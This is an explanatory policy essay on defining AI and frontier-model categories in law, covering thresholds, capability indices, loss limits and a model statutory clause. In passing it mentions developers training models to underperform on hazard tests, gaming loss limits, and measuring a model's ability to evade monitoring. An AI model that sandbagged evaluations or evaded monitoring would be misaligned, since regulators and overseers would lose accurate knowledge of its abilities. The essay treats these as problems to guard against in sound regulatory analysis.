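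### From technique to result: the 2026 law on gene-edited plants

EU legislators took eight years to respond to the ruling. Governments asked the European Commission for a study in 2019, the Commission proposed a law in July 2023, and Parliament and the Council adopted Regulation 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026. According to the Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, almost ten years after the ruling. Until then, the old rules continue to apply to gene-edited plants.

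The regulation covers plants produced by targeted mutagenesis or by cisgenesis, in which breeders insert genes from the same species or one that could cross with it. It divides them into two categories. The European Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* describes category 1 plants as equivalent to natural or conventionally bred ones. Once officials verify this equivalence, the plants are exempt from the GMO rules. Category 2 plants still need consent or authorisation. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, describes the change as a move from regulating how breeders made a plant to regulating its final genetic make-up.

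The new law still uses technique to decide which plants it covers, but uses a comparison to decide how strictly to treat them. A court may therefore have to decide in the 2030s what "equivalent" means, much as American courts have had to decide what "substantially similar" means. The comparison should be easier to apply than the American one if officials settle the method in advance. The Commission has until July 2028 to adopt detailed rules on what applicants must submit and how officials will verify it. Neither Russia nor Kazakhstan has a procedure like this for comparing AI with people.

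### Broadband and the end of deference

American law regulates an "information service" lightly and a "telecommunications service" much more strictly. Roughly, an information service offers customers the ability to obtain, store or process information, while a telecommunications service carries whatever data customers choose, unchanged, to wherever they choose. A broadband provider does some of both, since it carries customers' data and also runs services such as the one that turns a web address into a computer's numerical address.

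The stakes were high because the FCC needed the stricter category for its main "net neutrality" rules, which stop providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. Mondaq's *Why the FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down* traces the dispute to voluntary guidelines in 2005, which the FCC tried to enforce against a provider in 2008. From then on the classification depended largely on which party held the presidency:

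| FCC decision | Classification | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| 2002, on cable internet | Information service | Supreme Court upheld it in *Brand X*, 2005 |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | Upheld |
| 2018 | Information service | Upheld |
| April 2024 | Telecommunications service | Paused in August 2024, struck down in January 2025 |

Courts could uphold opposite classifications because of the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* attributes the survival of the earlier classifications to this doctrine. In *Brand X*, the Supreme Court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the FCC without holding that the agency's classification was the only correct one, so a later FCC could choose the other.

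The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024. Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* explains that the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, then had to find the best reading of the statute for itself. On 2 January 2025, the court ruled that broadband is an information service. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) reports that the court reached a similar conclusion for mobile broadband and struck down the FCC's rules. State net neutrality laws remained in force.

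Until 2024, under *Chevron*, an agency could have decided whether a search program or a points table met a federal statute's definition of AI, and courts would have accepted any reasonable answer. Now a company can ask a judge for the best reading, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades the judge. The notes that the White House budget office wrote on section 238(g) in 2024 would have carried little independent weight in such a case. This change should make definitions more stable once a court has ruled, because a new administration cannot reverse the ruling on its own. It also makes definitions harder to adapt, because judges no longer defer to an agency that stretches an old word to cover a new technology.

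Even before 2024, courts did not always defer to agencies. The D.C. Circuit applied *Chevron* to the autodialer rules and still found the FCC's reading of "capacity" unreasonable. Congress can still delegate after *Loper Bright*. If a statute expressly authorises an agency to define a term or set a number, courts must respect that delegation as long as the agency stays within its authority and reasons properly. The ruling therefore matters more for a vague phrase such as "human-like cognition" than for a compute threshold that an agency has express power to set. It does not govern how state courts interpret California's, New York's or Illinois's laws.

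The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act have never had the authority that *Chevron* gave American agencies' interpretations of statutes. The Court of Justice could reject the Commission's view on whether regression counts as AI, even if every national regulator had followed it for years.

### How AI definitions reach a judge

Courts have had little time to interpret the AI definitions, and many of the duties that depend on them do not start until 2027. The plant-breeding case took 40 months to produce an answer. The French groups went to court in March 2015, the judges there referred questions to the Court of Justice in October 2016, and it ruled in July 2018. At that pace, a lender that went to court over its credit scorer when the EU's high-risk duties start in December 2027 would get an answer in about April 2031. A case on a prohibited practice could settle what "AI system"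 means sooner, because those bans use the same term and have applied since February 2025.

The number of cases will also depend on who can sue. Under the 1991 telephone act, anyone who received an illegal call could claim at least $500, and lawyers could combine thousands of these claims in a class action, so courts had many chances to interpret the word "autodialer". Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois AI law. A company that receives a demand for a safety report may find it cheaper to comply than to argue about what counts as a frontier model. If most companies do that, the regulators' informal interpretations could stand for years without a judge reviewing them.

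## Writing a definition and keeping it current

It is better to begin with the harm the law should prevent than with the question of what AI is, where drafters often start. The next step is to decide who should bear the duties and which feature of a system or company tracks the harm. The drafter can then write a broad scope definition and a narrow regulated category, choose who may revise them and how fast, and test the text on systems it should and should not cover. A mistake at one step usually carries into later ones.

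### Naming the harm

"Harm from AI" is too vague to draft from, because unfair credit decisions and help with biological weapons come from different kinds of systems. "An AI system breaks into someone else's computers" is specific enough. Drafters can check for agreement by asking several of the bill's supporters whether it should cover a particular system, such as a small model that only finds flaws in software. If the supporters disagree, they probably have different harms in mind, and no wording will satisfy them all.

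*Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* (Jonas Schuett, 2023) argues that laws should define the main sources of the risk rather than rely on the term "AI", because existing definitions of AI fail basic requirements such as precision. These sources could be technical approaches such as reinforcement learning, applications such as facial recognition, or capabilities such as acting on the physical world.

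Defining AI by its application works well for facial recognition, where the application and the harm are closely linked. It is harder to do for a frontier model, which can both write a poem and attack a network. A list of technical approaches would also go out of date, as the one in the EU's first draft would have done without regular amendment. Of the sources of risk Schuett suggests using, capabilities are the most useful for frontier systems, provided someone can measure them.

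### Choosing who bears the duties

In 2025, Texas legislators considered HB 1709, a bill that would have put duties on the users of AI as well as its developers. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for systems whose decisions could materially affect access to jobs, loans and other services. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that a small business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the post. A drafter can catch this error by estimating how many people would have to comply and how many of them could prevent the harm. An employer, for example, has little chance of finding a dangerous tendency that a frontier model acquired in training.

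Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, would attach the duties to large developers instead of models or uses. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that some of the worst risks do not come from any one model. For example, a foreign government could steal an unpublished training method, or an employee could sabotage the company's safety monitoring. Regulating companies also makes it less important to define when a modified model becomes a new one, because the law can require reports at regular intervals instead of at each release.

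Their text still needs a definition of AI, because it counts only spending on models meant to have abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", which is again a comparison with humans. Suppose a social media company spends $3 billion on ranking advertisements and $600 million on language models. Whether the law covers the company depends on whether ranking advertisements is part of an effort to build such a model.

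Companies might also divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay below a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice in an industry with so few leading developers. But if dangerous models from smaller companies spread widely, they write, "we do not have any very good answer". The objection about smaller companies is the stronger one, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. A spending test suits duties about how a company runs its laboratory, but a law against a particular danger also needs some way to cover small developers' models.

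### Choosing a feature that tracks the harm

Thresholds are usually set in training compute, but 机器之心 reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Better counting rules can solve part of this problem. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that developers could hide much of their work if the rules let them leave out discarded branches of development or count only a single training run from start to finish.

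Even a complete count of compute would leave other problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should happen if a model above the threshold discovers a better design and the developer uses it to train a new model below the threshold. If the new model inherits the old one's status, so might every later model that uses the design, and the threshold would soon have little effect on which models are covered. They also ask how to count compute for a model that keeps learning after release, since using such a model also trains it.

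Testing a model for dangerous abilities measures its potential for harm more directly than compute or spending does. To test for hacking, an evaluator can build a copy of a company network with known security flaws and see how far the model gets. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them, and that such abilities may appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. Worse, if duties began only when a developer found a dangerous ability, the developer would have a reason not to look for one. A legislature can reduce that incentive by requiring tests above a compute or spending threshold and basing the heavier duties on the results.

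Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives the example of MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much more than 93% by answering correctly. A law with a threshold of 95% would therefore never have covered any model. A threshold of 85% would have worked in 2023, but by 2025 the test could no longer distinguish the leading models from the rest.

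### Composite indices

A composite index avoids some of this wear by combining many tests, so its publisher can add harder ones as models master the old ones. The formula that Ho and colleagues use to predict a model's score on a benchmark is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The computer finds the values that best fit the known scores.

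This scale has no natural zero, because adding one to every C and every D leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho's group therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at zero and measured everything else from there. A law that covered models "with an index score above 150" would have to specify a version of the index. Otherwise the index's publisher could change who has to comply by recalculating the scale, without any official deciding to change the law's coverage.

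The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99 on such an index, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. If the legal threshold were 155, Google could cite the estimate to argue that the model falls below it, while a regulator could cite the top of the interval to argue that the model is covered. The statute should specify which figure counts. Its drafters should also expect the pace of progress to change, because Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before.

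AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests limiting how capable companies' models may become, as measured by an index of benchmarks, some of them kept private so that developers cannot train for them. An index suits a law about the most advanced models in general, but it is a poor measure of a specific danger, because a model that is excellent at hacking and mediocre at everything else would get a modest overall score.

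### Limits on training loss

Two leading laboratories are discussing another measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers track how well their models predict text after pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The measure is the model's average loss on text it has not seen:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

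Each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and n is the number of tokens. A model that always gave that token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it is 2 here, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity (the loss) of about 0.68 to 0.70. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, up from 0.022 before. At the new rate, models would pass through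 Pachocki's range in about seven weeks, compared with almost 11 months at the old rate.

Kaplan welcomed the proposal in December but described three drawbacks, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. The most damaging is that loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table shows the approximate losses of four OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

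| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can change the figure by rearranging its training or the format of the evaluation. His third is that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also warned that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

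Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming a minimum limit on a model's loss. A developer could build a very capable model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero. Its loss on any text containing a Z would be infinite, so it would never break the limit. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones, such as training on data that makes a model worse only at predicting the test text.

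Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 200 on the same passage. If one company splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 300, their averages are 0.80 and 0.67, and only the second appears to have passed Pachocki's range. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove the difference. Another problem is that each company now measures loss on its own code. A shared test set would solve this, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily make one.

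They still support a loss limit as part of a wider system with an independent adjudicator. Loss is less suitable for a legal definition because the developer controls nearly everything that affects it, and o3 shows that a model can improve greatly while its loss stays the same. It would be more useful as evidence when a regulator examines a particular model. Kaplan would also combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

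### Broad scope, narrow category

Once the feature is chosen, the definition of AI itself matters little. Matthew Scherer explained in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) why AI is hard to define. People understand intelligence through their own abilities, and defining AI by the pursuit of goals instead raises the question of what it means for a machine to have a goal. Scherer settled for an openly circular working definition of AI as machines that can do tasks that would require intelligence if a human did them. Scherer's proposed statute would give an expert agency the power to define AI.

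The usual objection to a circular definition is that it covers far too much. Long division requires intelligence in a person, so a pocket calculator would count as AI. An agency given only this definition would in effect decide what the whole law covers. The objection is decisive if duties follow from the scope definition alone, but much weaker if they follow from a narrow regulated category. A legislature can borrow the OECD's wording for its scope definition and concentrate on defining the category.

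Drafters are relying too heavily on the scope definition if lawyers' questions about the bill are mostly about spreadsheets and regression. The opposite mistake is to add technical conditions to the definition that a future frontier system might not meet. Engineers can check for this by trying to describe an equally dangerous system that fails one of the conditions.

### Who may revise the text, and how fast

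Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley doubt that anyone can write a good definition of robots or AI in advance. In *You Might Be a Robot* (2020), they advise legislators to regulate behaviour rather than kinds of things where possible, and to let courts decide case by case what counts as a robot when the distinction matters. If a definition is unavoidable, they want it to be short-lived and preferably written by regulators rather than legislators.

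Casey and Lemley's approach suits prohibitions and claims for compensation better than duties to prepare. A ban on breaking into computers needs no definition of AI, but a developer has to know before training whether it must write a safety plan, and a court's answer may come years later. Their advice about short-lived definitions is more useful for such duties, though it leaves open who should revise the definitions.

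| Method | What it can change | Who decides | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | Compute threshold for systemic risk; criteria in Annex XIII | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Drafting, then three to six months |
| EU designation | Status of one model | Commission | No fixed period |
| California's yearly review | Three definitions, including "frontier model" | Legislature, after a department's report | About a year after the report |
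| Russian government decisions | Where only sovereign or national models are allowed | Government | No parliamentary vote needed |
| OECD revision | Definition of an AI system | All members, by consensus | More than four years last time |

The EU's delegated acts are reasonably fast and preserve some democratic control, since either Parliament or the Council can block a change but neither has to vote for it. Designation covers a single model that a general threshold misses. It gives that model's provider clear notice, but competitors may find it hard to predict whether their own models will be designated.

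California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes. SB 53 directs it to aim for definitions that developers can apply before they train a model and that outsiders can verify, which is sensible advice for any drafter. If the department reports on 1 January 2027 and the Legislature acts that year, the new definition would normally take effect in January 2028, when the compute needed for a given result may have fallen about sixfold.

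Russia's minimum of one billion parameters is in the statute, so changing it requires another federal law. But the government decides where foreign models are barred, and it can change that without amending the definition. A developer that watched only for amendments to the definition of "large foundation model" could therefore miss the change that affected it most. The OECD revises its definition slowly, and other texts, such as Congress's 2020 definition, do not automatically follow its revisions.

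The fastest method is to publish no rule. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, says that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". This lets officials respond to a new danger within days, but developers cannot prepare for a test they have not seen, and courts and legislators have little to check the decision against. At the other extreme, the 180-day wait for computer exports in the 1990s gave everyone notice of the limits, but the limits were out of date when they took effect. The Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, which Ziosi co-wrote, says that acting too early can entrench a bad policy, while acting too late can leave people exposed to serious risks.

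The legislature can reduce both problems by keeping some decisions and delegating others. Elected members should decide which harms the law covers and who can have duties under it, since those are political choices that change slowly. An agency can revise compute and test-score thresholds after a short consultation. US courts are also more likely to respect an express power to make these revisions than an agency's new reading of an old word. When officials start to rely on exemptions and individual letters, as they did with Nvidia's H20 chip, the published threshold probably needs revising.

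### What the proposals in Congress cover

By early December 2026 Congress had three main proposals on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. All three target advanced models, but they impose duties on different companies and at different stages of development.

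The original FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, based a company's obligations on its size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's sponsors said they were focusing on the largest developers and the most advanced models. This design might miss a company that trains a dangerous model on a small budget. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, which sets no binding federal safety standards.

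Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so it would do little about a model that a company keeps for its own use. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would have government evaluators test models before internal as well as external deployment. Even this might not help in a case like the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was still testing the models involved, unless "internal deployment" includes such tests.

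The SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator require companies to keep within limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. A limit on growth needs a fixed scale, so the problems with indices would become legal problems. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given result falls about fifteenfold in that time. If the final text included a compute figure, the regulator would need power to change it before the law took full effect.

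### A model clause

Suppose a legislature wants to prevent AI-assisted hacking and biological attacks. It has already defined an AI model in the OECD's terms, and now needs a regulated category:

1. A "covered model" is an AI model to which the presumption in paragraph 2 applies or which the Authority has designated under paragraph 3.
2. The Authority shall presume that a model is covered if its training has used, or its developer plans to use, more than 10^25 operations, and the developer and its affiliates spent more than $500 million on AI research and development in the previous calendar year. The count includes reinforcement learning, the generation of unpublished training data and the earlier training of any parameters the developer reuses, with no operation counted twice. A developer may rebut the presumption with results from the tests in the Schedule, but its duties continue until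 the Authority decides.
3. The Authority may test any AI model, and may designate it if it reaches the published score on a test of hacking or biological ability in the Schedule. The Authority shall test the model with commonly available tools, and shall test models that work together as one system. Duties begin 30 days after it notifies the developer.
4. The Authority shall review the figures in paragraph 2 and the Schedule by 1 March each year. It may change them by regulation after 30 days of public comment and 60 days' notice. The legislature may annul any change.
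5. If the Authority misses a review, the number of operations in paragraph 2 falls by half.

The last step is to try the clause on some invented systems, including a few that a developer's lawyer might choose.

| System | Should it be in? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot trained with 6 × 10^25 operations by a company that spends $5 billion | Yes | In, by presumption |
| The same company's unfinished model, planned at 3 × 10^26 | Yes | In, by presumption |
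| Start-up's hacking model, trained with 10^24 | Yes | In only if designated |
| Specialised biology model that could help an attacker | Yes | In only if designated |
| Bank's credit scorer | No | Out |
| Student's fine-tuned copy of an open frontier model | Usually not | Out unless designated |
| Retailer's lightly fine-tuned copy of the same model, with $600 million spent on AI | No | In, by presumption |

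The result for the retailer is a mistake. Its own training might have used a thousandth of the total compute, but the clause also counts the original developer's compute and the retailer's spending on unrelated AI. The drafter could add that the presumption does not apply where other companies did more than three-quarters of the training. This matches the EU's one-third guideline for modified models. If a small amount of further training made the model much better at hacking, the Authority could still designate it.

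Better wording alone would not ensure that the Authority finds the start-up's model. Paragraph 3 covers the model in principle, but the Authority first has to suspect that it exists and then have staff who can test it. A model that its developer has told nobody about could go undetected for a long time. A lower compute threshold would catch more such models, but also many more harmless ones. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather their definition of work that makes AI more capable include harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. That preference is easier to defend for a duty to register a model than for a ban on training it.

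Developers may also train a model to do badly on the Schedule's tests. The Authority can publish the subjects and passing scores but keep the questions secret, though this gives developers less notice than a compute figure does. A developer near the passing score would not know its status until the Authority tested the model, so the clause delays the duties until after a designation.

Paragraph 5 is the most open to criticism, because it changes the law when officials do nothing. But a falling threshold gives developers a reason to want the review finished, while letting the presumption expire would give them a reason to obstruct it. The automatic reduction is too small to replace a review. After one missed year the threshold would be 5 × 10^24, but with a sixfold gain in efficiency a developer could match last year's 10^25 model using about 1.7 × 10^24, which is still below the threshold.
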